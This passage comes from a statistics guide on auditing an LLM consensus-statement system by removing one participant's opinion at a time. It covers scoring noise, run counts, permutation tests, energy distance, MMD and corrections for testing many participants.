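These two terms are enough when the audit concerns one group. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise in a model's answers to given questions from the noise in which questions were drawn, and notes that only the first matters to someone who cares about one specific set of questions. An auditor of one group is in that position because the group's opinions are fixed. To say how the system treats people in general, the auditor would need many groups, and more runs on one group would not make up for having too few.

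The auditor can estimate both variances from the pilot if she scores each statement m times, with m at least 2. The scoring variance, σ_s², is the average variance among scores of the same statement. To get the generation variance, she takes the variance of the statements' average scores and subtracts σ_s²/m, because those averages still contain some scoring noise.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, did such an analysis for summaries of Amazon reviews. They took five questions about products, each with five reviews. For every possible subset of a question's reviews, GPT-4o wrote three summaries and scored each one three times, from 0 to 10, on how well it covered the product's main features. They attributed 53% of the variance to writing the summaries and 47% to scoring them.

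Their figure for writing is the variance of averages of three scores, so it still includes a third of the scoring noise. They also calculated variances by dividing by three, but an unbiased estimate from three values divides by two. Correcting both attributes about 44% of the variance to writing and 56% to scoring. These shares are for a temperature of 0.1, which makes summaries unusually similar. In a separate test, summaries of the same reviews had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 at that temperature and 0.73 at a temperature of 1, the setting of the 2022 consensus system. Writing would therefore probably account for a larger share in a consensus audit.

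Ye and Yoganarasimhan calculate the variance of Shapley values by assuming that the summaries of different subsets are independent, which lets them add the variances and ignore covariances. This is reasonable for the writing, because each subset's summary uses fresh random draws. It is less certain for the scoring, because their prompt asks the scorer to compare several summaries, so one strong summary could affect the scores of the others. An auditor can avoid this problem by scoring each statement in a separate request. The assumption also fails if the two arms share random numbers, because that method relies on covariance between the arms to reduce the variance of their difference.

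Ye and Yoganarasimhan chose one summary per subset with four scorings. In a test with a single summary per subset, the variance of the Shapley values fell from about 0.25 with one scoring to 0.05 with four, and further scorings added little. If writing causes about half of the variance and each repetition used new summaries, four scorings would have reduced the variance by only 35% to 42%, not 80%. The repetitions therefore probably scored the same summaries again. If so, the test shows how quickly scoring noise averages out, but not how much the result depends on which summary GPT-4o wrote. One fixed summary suits their main purpose of comparing methods of approximating Shapley values on the same data. In an audit with one statement per arm, however, no number of repeated scorings would reduce the generation noise.

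The next table shows how much repeated scoring reduces the number of runs per arm that the voting-age audit needs to detect a change of 0.05 at the 5% level. It assumes a standard deviation of 0.10 when each statement is scored once.

| Scorings per statement | Scoring is 56% of the variance | Scoring is 10% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 63 |
| 2 | 46 | 60 |
| 4 | 37 | 59 |
| 8 | 33 | 58 |
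| No limit | 28 | 57 |

Four scorings save 26 runs per arm in the noisy case and four in the other. Whether they are worth it depends on the relative cost. If a run costs c_g and a scoring costs c_s, the cheapest number of scorings per statement is about

√( (σ_s² / σ_g²) × (c_g / c_s) )

When a run costs as much as 20 scorings, this gives five scorings in the noisy case and one or two in the other.

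The share of score variance that comes from scoring noise differs too much between published studies to borrow a figure from one of them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of language models as judges, 44.7% of the variance in scores was noise within the same question. Shaik and colleagues graded thousands of narrow claims by majority vote of three judges, and the standard deviation between sets of answers was about 1.6 to 3.1 times the standard deviation between gradings. They concluded that money was better spent on new answers than on new gradings.

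Repeating a scorer does not remove its consistent biases. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that differences in judges' generosity made up over 94% of the variance in one benchmark's results. Such a constant difference cancels in an audit if the same scorer handles both arms. If a scorer prefers certain wordings, the formula above counts the resulting variation in scores as generation variance.

If the conclusion is meant to hold for other scorers, adding a different scorer is more useful than repeating the same one. Messing (2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*) used a pilot to project the precision of many designs for a safety test. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each lowered the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Extending this to five prompts and eight repetitions lowered it by only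 another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

### One set of full-input runs for five participants

The comparisons for all five participants can use the same full-input runs, so the 1% level requires six arms of 94 runs, or 564 in total. Separate full-input runs for each participant would require 10 arms, or 940 runs.

A larger full-input arm saves more, because each run in it improves all five comparisons while a removal run improves only one. With n₀ full-input runs and n removal runs per participant, the variance of one estimated removal effect is

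σ² × (1/n₀ + 1/n)

For p participants, the total is smallest when n₀ is about n × √p. With five participants and the requirements above, this gives 68 removal runs for each person and 153 full-input runs, or 5 × 68 + 153 = 493 runs in total.

If each run produces 16 drafts and predicts each person's score for each draft, those 493 runs involve 7,888 drafts and 34,000 predictions. Ye and Yoganarasimhan paid about $1.30 for 255 summaries of product reviews, with four scorings each. At that rate, the audit would cost about $40. This estimate is very rough because prices change and opinions may be longer than product reviews.

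Chance variation in a shared baseline shifts all five estimates together, so their errors are correlated. The correlation between any two participants' errors is n / (n + n₀), which is 0.5 when the arms are equal and 0.31 when n = 68 and n₀ = 153. Five estimates that all point the same way are therefore weaker evidence than five independent ones, and a reader may mistake an unusual baseline for a pattern in the group.

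The difference between two participants' effects depends only on their removal runs, because the baseline cancels. The larger baseline leaves fewer removal runs, which makes this comparison slightly less precise. Its standard error is 0.017 with 68 removal runs per participant and 0.015 with 94. An auditor who mainly wants to rank participants should keep the number of baseline runs closer to the number of removal runs per participant.

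### Mixing the runs

With five removal arms, the auditor can mix the runs in blocks so that a change in the service affects all the arms about equally. Each of the 68 blocks has one removal run per participant and two full-input runs, and every fourth block has a third full-input run. She randomises the order of the runs separately in each block, because a fixed rotation could coincide with a regular pattern in the server's load. If a new model version arrives during the audit, she should still report it and analyse the two periods separately, since an average over both versions would not describe either one.

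Different companies may also serve the same model with different hardware or settings. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports four repeated runs with three inexpensive models on 200 proofs. The standard deviation between runs was 0.024 for the model served by ten providers and 0.011 for the one served almost entirely by a single provider. Three models are too few to separate the effect of the providers from that of the models. Still, an auditor who can run every regeneration on the provider that produced the group's statement should do so.

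### Controlling the order of the opinions

Removing an opinion also shortens the prompt and moves up the opinions that came after it. If the system always lists opinions in order of arrival, removing the first participant's opinion puts the second participant's first, and the statement may change because of this new order rather than what the removed participant wrote. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that telling groups of three language-model agents that their relations were good made them agree more often, and that the size of this effect depended partly on the order of the statements in the prompt. The agents answered multiple-choice questions, so the result only suggests that order could matter for consensus statements.

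One remedy is to draw a new random order for every run in both arms. Over many runs, each remaining participant then appears in every position equally often, so nobody's result depends on who followed her. This requires no change to the system if it already shuffles opinions, as the 2022 system did. If it normally uses a fixed order, shuffling changes the system and may add variance. In either case, shuffling does not correct for the shorter prompt.

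The other remedy is to replace the removed person's opinion with a neutral placeholder, such as "This participant did not give an opinion". This keeps everyone else in place and the number of entries the same. To match the length as well, the auditor would have to add filler text. But the model may respond to the placeholder, for example by writing that some members were undecided. The system would also have to leave the placeholder out of the simulated election, or it would predict a vote for someone with no stated view.

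Whether to use a placeholder or leave out the participant's entry depends on what removal is supposed to mean. A placeholder represents a participant who takes part but says nothing, while omission represents one who is absent. Leave-one-out regeneration is normally meant to measure absence, so the better default is to omit the entry and use random order in both arms. The auditor can add a smaller set of placeholder runs as a check. If the two methods give clearly different results, the auditor should not attribute the whole difference to the content of the missing opinion.

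### Confidence intervals and statements of two types

With dozens of runs per arm, the estimated effect plus or minus 1.96 standard errors usually gives a good 95% confidence interval. The auditor can instead use the bootstrap, which needs no formula for the standard error. She randomly draws, with replacement, as many runs from each arm as it contains and recalculates the effect. She repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

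The auditor has to resample whole runs, with all their scorings. Resampling whole blocks is better, because it uses the same full-input runs for all five participants and so preserves the correlation between their errors. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* follows the same principle, using the same questions in all six experimental conditions in each of its 100,000 resamples. When a resample contains the same run twice, the auditor should leave out the zero embedding distance between the run and its copy.

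Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages over many observations, and Wang found that his variance formulas agreed with it. The bootstrap is more useful for medians, corrected distances and other measures without a simple formula, but it does not make up for a small sample. With ten runs per arm, a bootstrap interval for a difference between averages is typically about 12% narrower than one based on the t distribution, and the t interval is more reliable if the scores are roughly normal.

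Both methods can fail when statements are of two distinct types. Suppose 95% of full-input statements oppose a lower voting age and score around 0.2, while 5% support it and score around 0.8. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.03 within each type but 0.134 over all statements. A pilot of 20 runs has a 36% chance of containing no supportive statement. The auditor would then estimate a standard deviation of about 0.03 and plan six runs per arm instead of the 114 she needs. The bootstrap cannot correct this because it only resamples statements from the pilot.

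Rare claims have the same problem. If a recommendation appears in none of 20 runs, every bootstrap sample also contains none, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Yet a recommendation that appears in 14% of all statements would be missing from 20 runs about one time in 20. An exact binomial interval for the proportion accounts for this.

With enough runs of both types, the average score is again close to normally distributed, but it may not be close to any actual statement's score. If half the statements score 0.2 and half score 0.8, the average is 0.5, which suggests a balanced statement that the system never writes. The auditor should plot the pilot scores before calculating anything from them. If they form two separate clusters, the share of statements in each is a better main measure than the average, and she should calculate the number of runs needed to detect a difference between two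 proportions.

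## Testing whether one removal changed the statement

With dozens of runs per arm and one score per statement, the auditor can use a confidence interval to check whether a removal effect is distinguishable from zero. A permutation test also works when there are few runs, which make the interval less reliable, or when each statement is represented by an embedding of hundreds of numbers instead of one score, because the test assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. Its null hypothesis is that full-input and removal statements come from the same distribution. If that is true, the "full-input" and "removal" labels are interchangeable, and the auditor can shuffle them at random to see what differences resampling noise alone would produce.

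### Shuffling the labels

The auditor first chooses a statistic that grows as the arms move apart, such as the absolute difference between their average stance scores. The test then has five steps:

1. She calculates the statistic for the real arms.
2. She pools the statements from both arms.
3. She deals out the labels at random, keeping the size of each arm the same.
4. She recalculates the statistic for the relabelled arms.
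5. She repeats steps 3 and 4 many times and counts the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the real one.

If b of m shuffles reach the real value, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

Suppose three full-input statements have stance scores of 30, 40 and 55, and three removal statements have scores of 50, 60 and 65. The averages differ by 16.7 points. There are only 20 ways to assign the six statements to the full-input and removal groups, three to each, so the auditor can check them all. Three of the 19 alternatives to the real split give a difference at least as large, in either direction. The p-value is therefore (1 + 3) / (1 + 19) = 0.20, and the difference could easily be resampling noise.

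The added ones count the real split, which is as likely as any other if the null hypothesis is true. Phipson and Smyth (2010) found in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, a genetics paper, that many people leave it out and report b/m. Under the null hypothesis, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. With 20 shuffles, b/m is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1, which has a probability of 2/21, so a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 9.5%. In a study with 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none differed between the groups, and no correction for multiple tests could remove them.

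*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if the shuffles differ from one another and from the real split. Random shuffles sometimes repeat a split, which makes the p-value slightly too large and the test slightly conservative. When the arms are very small, listing every split avoids the problem.

Shuffling needs no new statements, so it takes almost no computing time. A p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007 with 999 shuffles and about 0.002 with 9,999. The auditor should fix the number of shuffles and the random seed in advance, so that she can't reshuffle a borderline result until it falls below 0.05.

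### Why the auditor shuffles statements and not similarity scores

When the statistic uses distances or similarities between statements, the test should shuffle the statements and recalculate those numbers, not shuffle the numbers directly. The 2024 version of Rauba and colleagues' method shuffled the similarity scores, which assumed that they were exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025), corrected this by shuffling the outputs and recalculating every similarity.

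The correction matters because one unusual statement affects many scores. Moving that statement's label moves all of those scores together, just as they would change together in a fresh set of runs. Shuffling the scores separately splits them up, so the shuffled results vary less than real repetitions of the audit would.

The error can be large. Suppose the embeddings are normally distributed, the removal has no effect, and the auditor compares the average of the 100 squared distances between arms with the average of the 45 within the full-input arm. Shuffling the 145 distances would underestimate the standard deviation of that difference by about a third, so a two-sided test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 18% of the time. In genetics, Phipson and Smyth similarly recommend shuffling samples instead of genes because the genes in one sample are not independent.

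### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

Rauba and colleagues call their method distribution-based perturbation analysis. A perturbation is any change to the prompt or the model, so removing an opinion counts as one. The method needs no access to the inside of the model, so an auditor who can only run the system can use it.

The auditor generates k outputs from the original prompt and k from the changed one, and embeds each output. She then computes two sets of cosine similarities. P₀ contains the k(k − 1)/2 similarities between pairs of outputs from the original prompt, and P₁ contains the k² similarities between an output from the original prompt and one from the changed prompt. If the change had no effect, the two sets should have similar distributions.

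To measure how much they differ, the method uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σₓ P₀(x) log [P₀(x) / M(x)] + ½ Σₓ P₁(x) log [P₁(x) / M(x)]

Here x runs over the possible similarity values, P₀(x) and P₁(x) are the shares of each set with that value, and M is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 when the sets have the same distribution and log 2, about 0.69, when they have no value in common. If 80% of the similarities in P₀ are high and 20% are low, and P₁ is split evenly between high and low, the divergence is about 0.05.

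An auditor has to sort the similarities into bins before using this formula. Two lists of long decimals rarely share a value, so without bins the divergence would be at its maximum for every split and the test could never detect a change. Bin width affects the result, so she should fix it in advance.

The divergence is the effect size. To get the p-value, the auditor pools the 2k outputs, treats a random k of them as the original outputs, rebuilds both sets of similarities, and recalculates the divergence. She repeats this many times, then applies the formula that adds one to the numerator and denominator.

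In a consensus audit, the method could miss a shift because P₀ contains similarities only from the original arm. In an earlier invented example, removing a participant shifted the statements but also made them more alike, so the average distance between arms equalled the average distance within the original arm. P₀ and P₁ would then have the same average.

### Effect sizes that look alike

In their main experiment, Rauba and colleagues again put instructions such as "Act as a doctor" before a health question. The table gives the results for GPT-4, averaged over five repetitions. (NeurIPS is a machine-learning conference.)

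| Added role | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Comedian | 0.32 | Below 0.001 |
| NeurIPS reviewer | 0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Child | 0.27 | Not significant |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | Not significant |
| Doctor | 0.22 | Not significant |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | Not significant |
| Nurse | 0.20 | Not significant |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | Not significant |

An effect size of 0.28 was significant and one of 0.27 was not, while roles with no detectable effect still scored around 0.2. The divergence has the same upward bias as a raw distance, and the size needed to count as evidence varies between comparisons. For Mistral-7B, a smaller model, the reviewer role again had an effect size of 0.28, but it was not significant. For Gemma-2-9B, another small model, the nurse role had a significant effect size of 0.24.

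An effect size is therefore evidence of influence only if the auditor also reports what shuffling the same statements produces. In the GPT-4 experiment, an effect size of 0.22 was compatible with no change, but if organisers told a participant only that removing her opinion had an effect of that size, she might reasonably think she had changed the statement.

The results depended heavily on the choice of embedding. With OpenAI's ada-002, which most of the experiments used, three of the eight roles were significant in a further test, with effect sizes from 0.26 to 0.33. With each of three other embeddings, all eight were significant, at effect sizes as low as 0.02. Rauba and colleagues emphasise that the child and comedian roles had the largest effects with nearly every embedding. This is some reassurance about the ranking, but an auditor who has to tell a participant whether a removal changed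 the statement would give different answers with different embeddings.

Replacing the Jensen-Shannon divergence had a similar effect. In one comparison of measures, two of the eight roles were significant with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and all eight were significant with energy distance, which the section below explains. The paper describes the decisions as consistent across measures, but these results do not support that.

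One explanation is that "Act as a nurse" changes the answers slightly and only some measures are sensitive enough to detect it. The null hypothesis is exact equality, and almost any change to a prompt, including deleting a paragraph, probably alters some probabilities. So with enough runs, a sensitive test might find a significant effect for every participant.

*Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) deals with this problem by widening the null hypothesis to include changes to a query that do not affect its meaning. A consensus auditor could similarly reword the participant's opinion without changing its content, and also regenerate the statements from that version. If removing the opinion changes the statements no more than rewording it does, the test has probably detected the system's sensitivity to wording rather than the participant's influence.

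Longer prompts made changes harder to detect. Rauba and colleagues repeated the role experiment with prompts of 100 to 900 tokens. Five roles were significant at 200 tokens and none at 800 or 900. The decline was uneven, since three medical roles were significant at 600 tokens and the comedian was not. The five 200-word opinions considered earlier would make a longer prompt than any in the experiment. But removing one opinion deletes about a fifth of the text, while a role adds only a few words, so a removal may be easier to detect than these results suggest.

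Rauba and colleagues describe their paper as "conceptual in its scope" and call for stronger evidence, tests in other fields and clearer guidance on choosing embeddings and distances. Their experiments on changed prompts all concern health questions, and none involves a consensus system. The method is best seen as a sound way to organise the comparison, but each auditor still has to check the settings.

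In another experiment, they made changes that should not affect medical advice, such as a different patient name, and changes that should, such as a cholesterol level that puts the patient in another risk group. They counted how often the test detected each kind and used the counts to compare models, but an auditor can use them to compare settings. For example, she could change participants' names in the prompt, which should rarely give a significant result, and replace one opinion with its opposite, which usually should.

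### The corrected distance

A statistic that uses the distances within both arms avoids the weakness of P₀ and removes the upward bias. The corrected distance is

D = 2 × (mean distance between arms) − (mean distance within the full-input arm) − (mean distance within the removal arm)

In the earlier example with equal variances, the average squared distance was 0.09 between arms and 0.08 within each arm, so D = 2 × 0.09 − 0.08 − 0.08 = 0.02. D is also 0.02 in the example where the removal made the statements more alike. For squared distances, D is on average twice the squared shift between the arms' average embeddings, and that squared shift was 0.01 in both examples.

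*Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) gives a form of the calculation that shows why D averages zero when nothing has changed. For any two full-input statements and any two removal statements, this form takes half the sum of the four distances between arms and subtracts both distances within arms. D is the average of this quantity over all such sets of four statements. If all the statements come from the same distribution, every distance has the same expected value e, so the quantity averages ½ × 4e − e − e = 0, and so does D.

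In a single audit, D can be negative, because an estimate that averages zero must sometimes fall below zero. An auditor should report a negative value unchanged, since replacing it with zero would bring back part of the upward bias.

Some software averages over all pairs within an arm, including each statement paired with itself at a distance of zero. With ten runs per arm, this lowers a within-arm average of 0.08 to 0.072, so the corrected distance averages 0.016 even when the removal has no effect. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Energy statistics*, prefer this version because it is never negative, which makes it easier to read as a distance. The unbiased version, which leaves out these self-pairs, is better for reporting a participant's influence.

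The choice between the two versions does not affect the p-value if the arms have the same number of runs. Shuffling does not change the total of all the distances in the pool, so a split with a larger average distance between arms must have a smaller total distance within them. Both versions therefore rank the shuffles in the same order, as does the plain average distance between arms. With arms of different sizes, such as 153 full-input runs and 68 removal runs, the order can differ, so the auditor should choose one version in advance.

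### Energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy

What the test can detect depends on whether the auditor squares the distances. Suppose every full-input statement has a stance score of 50, while half of the removal statements score 20 and half score 80. The participant's opinion kept the statements balanced, but the average score is 50 with or without it.

| Average over pairs of runs | Distance | Squared distance |
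|---|---|---|
| Between arms | 30 | 900 |
| Within the full-input arm | 0 | 0 |
| Within the removal arm | 30 | 1,800 |
| Corrected distance | 30 | 0 |

The effect disappears with squared distances, because their corrected version measures only the difference between averages. With ordinary distances, the corrected version is the energy distance. Székely and Rizzo show that its true value is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough runs it can detect any difference between them. The same holds for distances raised to any power strictly between 0 and 2.

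One minus the cosine similarity is half a squared distance, by the conversion given earlier. An auditor who puts these values into the formula can therefore detect only a shift in the average embedding. To avoid this limit, she can first convert each similarity s to the ordinary distance √(2 − 2s).

An energy distance of 30 is hard to interpret because its scale depends on the measure. In *Energy distance*, Rizzo and Székely (2016) suggest dividing it by twice the average distance between arms, which gives a number from 0 to 1. In the example this is 30/60, or 0.5. They get the p-value from a permutation test because the energy distances that chance would produce depend on the unknown distribution of the data.

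Maximum mean discrepancy reaches a similar result from another direction. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, imagine every smooth function that could score the observations, within a limit on its size. They look for the one whose average score differs most between the two samples. For suitable sets of functions, the square of this largest difference has a simple form:

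MMD² = (mean similarity within one arm) + (mean similarity within the other) − 2 × (mean similarity between arms)

A function called a kernel calculates the similarities. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between two embeddings and the auditor chooses the width h. With this kernel, as with energy distance, the true value is zero only if the distributions are the same. A certain choice of kernel makes the two methods equivalent.

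This approach can also show where the arms differ. Gretton and colleagues call the function with the largest difference the witness function. The auditor can estimate its value for a statement, up to a constant factor, by subtracting the statement's average similarity to the removal arm from its average similarity to the full-input arm. If she reads the statements with the highest and lowest values, she may find, for example, that the full-input ones mention a trial period and the others do not. She can describe this pattern to the participant, but she would need new runs to test it properly, because she found it by looking at these ones.

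### The smallest p-value that a few runs can give

The p-value cannot fall below one divided by the number of possible splits, however different the arms are. With three runs per arm there are 20 splits, so the minimum is 0.05. The minimum doubles to 0.10 if swapping the two arms leaves the statistic unchanged, because each split then has a mirror image with the same value. Phipson and Smyth point out that this happens in any two-sided test with arms of equal size. It also happens with the corrected distance, energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy.

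| Runs per arm | Possible splits | Smallest p-value | Smallest p-value if swapping the arms changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

An audit with three runs per arm therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.05, even if all the full-input statements oppose a lower voting age and all the removal statements support it. Drawing thousands of random shuffles does not help, because about one in 20 will reproduce the real split. An auditor who needs a stricter significance level because she is testing several participants needs more runs, and five per arm are enough to reach 1%.

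A test with a low minimum can still be unlikely to detect an effect. With five runs per arm, a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power only if the effect is at least about two standard deviations. The earlier calculation of 63 runs per arm was for an effect of half a standard deviation.

### A simple test on the stance score

If the auditor expects a participant's opinion to move the statement for or against a lower voting age, she can test the difference between average stance scores and ignore the embeddings. She can shuffle the labels as before or, with dozens of runs, use an ordinary t-test. Comparing stance scores has more power to detect the expected change, because embeddings also reflect differences in tone, length and topic, which only add noise to this test.

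Suppose the embeddings vary by the same amount in ten independent directions, and removing a participant shifts the average in only one of them, which corresponds to stance. If a test on that direction alone has 80% power, a test on the average of the whole embedding has about 42%. With fifty directions instead of ten, it has about 19%. Real embeddings do not vary equally in all directions, and a stance score adds its own noise, so the actual loss of power could be much smaller or larger.

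The stance test can detect only changes in stance. If the participant's opinion led the statement to recommend civics teaching before any change to the voting age, the stance score might be 50 in both arms even though the embeddings differed. A test of averages would also miss the removal that split the statements between 20 and 80. For that case, the auditor can calculate the energy distance from the stance scores, which detects changes in their spread as well as their average and avoids noise from the other embedding directions.

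An auditor can usually guess from a participant's written opinion what her influence would look like, so a test on a stance score or a named claim is a sensible main test. A test on embeddings is a useful secondary check for unexpected changes. If only the embedding test is significant, the auditor can report that something in the statements changed, but not that the participant moved the group's position.

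### Paired runs and blocks

Shuffling labels freely is valid only if every statement could equally well have had any label. Rizzo and Székely warn that this condition fails for data where order matters, such as time series. If an auditor generates all the full-input statements first and the provider then changes the model, the test may give a very small p-value because of the model change rather than the removal, and shuffling the labels cannot reveal this error.

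Runs that share random numbers come in pairs, so the auditor should swap labels only within each pair. For stance scores, the auditor calculates the difference within each pair and randomly flips its sign. Shuffling labels across pairs would lose the precision that sharing random numbers was meant to provide.

Swapping within pairs leaves fewer possible arrangements than shuffling independent runs. Five pairs have 2⁵ = 32, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, compared with 0.008 for five independent runs per arm. At least six pairs are needed to reach the 5% level. The test also requires each pair of scores to be equally likely in either order, which equal distributions do not guarantee when the runs share random numbers. This should matter little with dozens of pairs and a test of the average difference.

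Gretton and colleagues give a simplified formula for the corrected distance that happens to solve the earlier problem of paired statements being unusually close together. It leaves out the distance within each pair and uses only distances between different pairs, whose random draws are independent.

If the auditor has mixed the runs in blocks, she shuffles the labels within each block. In the design with one removal run per participant and two full-input runs, testing one participant uses three runs from each block, any of which could carry the removal label. Each comparison then uses runs from about the same time, even if the service changes between blocks.

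### When the result is not significant

With 20 runs per arm, a test at the 5% level misses a true effect of half a standard deviation about two times out of three, so a p-value above 0.05 does not show that a participant had no influence. A p-value of 0.21 also does not mean there is a 21% chance that the participant had no influence, because it is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true.

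Rauba and colleagues state that a non-significant result means no detectable change under the chosen similarity function, but does not imply that the two distributions of texts are the same. Energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy are guaranteed to detect any difference only as the number of runs grows without limit. Gretton and colleagues note that no test has guaranteed performance at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the distributions.

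A confidence interval shows which effect sizes the audit has ruled out. Suppose stance scores on a scale from 0 to 1 average 0.41 with a participant's opinion and 0.45 without it, with 20 runs per arm and a standard deviation of 0.10. The p-value is about 0.21, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.10. The interval includes zero, but it also includes effects up to twice the smallest change that matters, 0.05. The auditor can tell the participant that the audit did not detect an effect on the stance score but could have missed one large enough to matter. To conclude that any effect is too small to matter, the auditor would need an equivalence test, which assumes the effect is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise.

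## Setting thresholds when every participant is tested

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in 20 when a removal has no effect. That may be acceptable when one participant asks about her own opinion, but an auditor who tests everyone runs that risk with each person. If nobody in a group of five has any influence and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With a hundred participants it is over 99%, and the auditor should expect about five false findings.

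The comparisons are correlated because they share the full-input runs. With five participants and arms of equal size, this correlation lowers the chance of at least one false finding to about 18%, but false findings tend to occur together.

### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so an audit of five participants at the 5% level tests each one at 1%. The chance of any false finding in the audit then stays at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated. Rauba and colleagues suggest it as the default for an audit of many changes to a prompt, with extra runs to restore the lost power. The number of extra runs grows slowly with the number of participants. To detect a change of 0.05 when stance scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, as in the earlier invented example, the auditor needs 63 runs per arm without a correction,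 94 for five participants and 150 for a hundred. She also needs more shuffles if she uses a permutation test, because a hundred participants require a p-value of at most 0.0005 and 999 shuffles cannot give one below 0.001.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never yields fewer findings. The auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

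Dunnett's method is designed for comparing several arms with a shared baseline, and it uses the correlation between the comparisons. With five participants and arms of equal size, the threshold is 2.51 standard errors from zero, compared with 2.58 under Bonferroni. This lowers the required runs per arm from 94 to 90. The method assumes roughly normal averages and equal variances, so it suits stance scores with dozens of runs better than embeddings.

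The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false. With m participants, the auditor compares the i-th smallest p-value with a limit of 0.05 × i/m. She counts the largest p-value at or below its limit, and all the smaller ones, as findings. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. The table applies the limits to five invented p-values.

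| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, four of these participants would count as having changed the statement. Benjamini-Hochberg leaves three, Holm two and Bonferroni one.

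The choice of correction depends on what the auditor will report. A finding about a named person calls for Holm or Dunnett, because even one false finding harms someone. The false discovery rate applies to a list as a whole, so if 20 people are on the list, one of them may be there by chance, with no way to tell which one.

A list is good enough for screening a large group, as long as the auditor checks the people on it with fresh runs before telling them anything. Suppose ten of a hundred participants have a real effect and each test has 80% power. On average, uncorrected tests at the 5% level would find eight of the ten and flag 4.5 others, so more than a third of the list would be false positives.

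If one participant complains and the auditor tests only her, no correction is necessary because there is only one test. The choice is less obvious when the organisers test all five participants and send each a private letter. A correction is safer whenever the organisers would have reported any of the results, because participants will compare letters and talk about whichever one shows a change. One could still argue for testing each participant at the 5% level, since each letter concerns one person.

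### Significant changes that do not matter

With enough runs, any difference becomes statistically significant, including differences too small to matter. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Llama 3 8B answered two nearly identical questions about whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. It said yes to one 87.0% of the time and to the other 94.8% of the time. The paper used 168,700 answers per question, but about 210 per question would have given 80% power to detect that difference. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), two training runs that differed only in their seed had errors 0.013 apart on the paper's scale, which was also statistically significant.

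An auditor therefore has to decide what the smallest change that matters is, and the most direct way is to ask people. She can generate spare statements, pick pairs with different stance scores, and ask people whether they would object to receiving one statement in place of the other. She then sets the threshold at the score difference where a chosen share of them, such as half, object.

If the outcome measure is a human rating, published differences can help in choosing a threshold. Setting the smallest change that matters at half a point would treat the 0.47-point gap from the 2022 exclusion experiment as unimportant, which is hard to defend. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) treated 5 percentage points as negligible because its two main groups of models were 30 to 48 points apart, and it repeated the analysis with 3 and 7 points to see whether the conclusion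 held.

A threshold can also be based on how much the output changes when an opinion is reworded without altering its meaning. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison for medical questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed a model's answer in 14.9% of 919 cases, and paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first rate alone does not show gender bias. When the paper reanalysed an earlier study with paraphrases as the comparison, only 5 of 120 tests were significant at the 5% level, and about six would be expected by chance if there were no effects. The same approach did find clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies, so it can still detect some effects.

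In a consensus audit, the auditor needs several rewordings of the participant's paragraph. *perturber* (2026), a rewording service, can change the vocabulary, register or reading level, or translate the text into another language and back. A separate model checks whether the meaning has survived, but when the text is an opinion, the participant is a better judge of that.

Sampling noise also makes the rewordings look more different than they are. Suppose the auditor makes eight versions with 60 runs each, and the eight average stance scores have a standard deviation of 0.024 (an invented figure). Noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.10/√60, or 0.013. Subtracting the noise variance leaves √(0.024² − 0.013²), so rewording itself moves the average by about 0.02.

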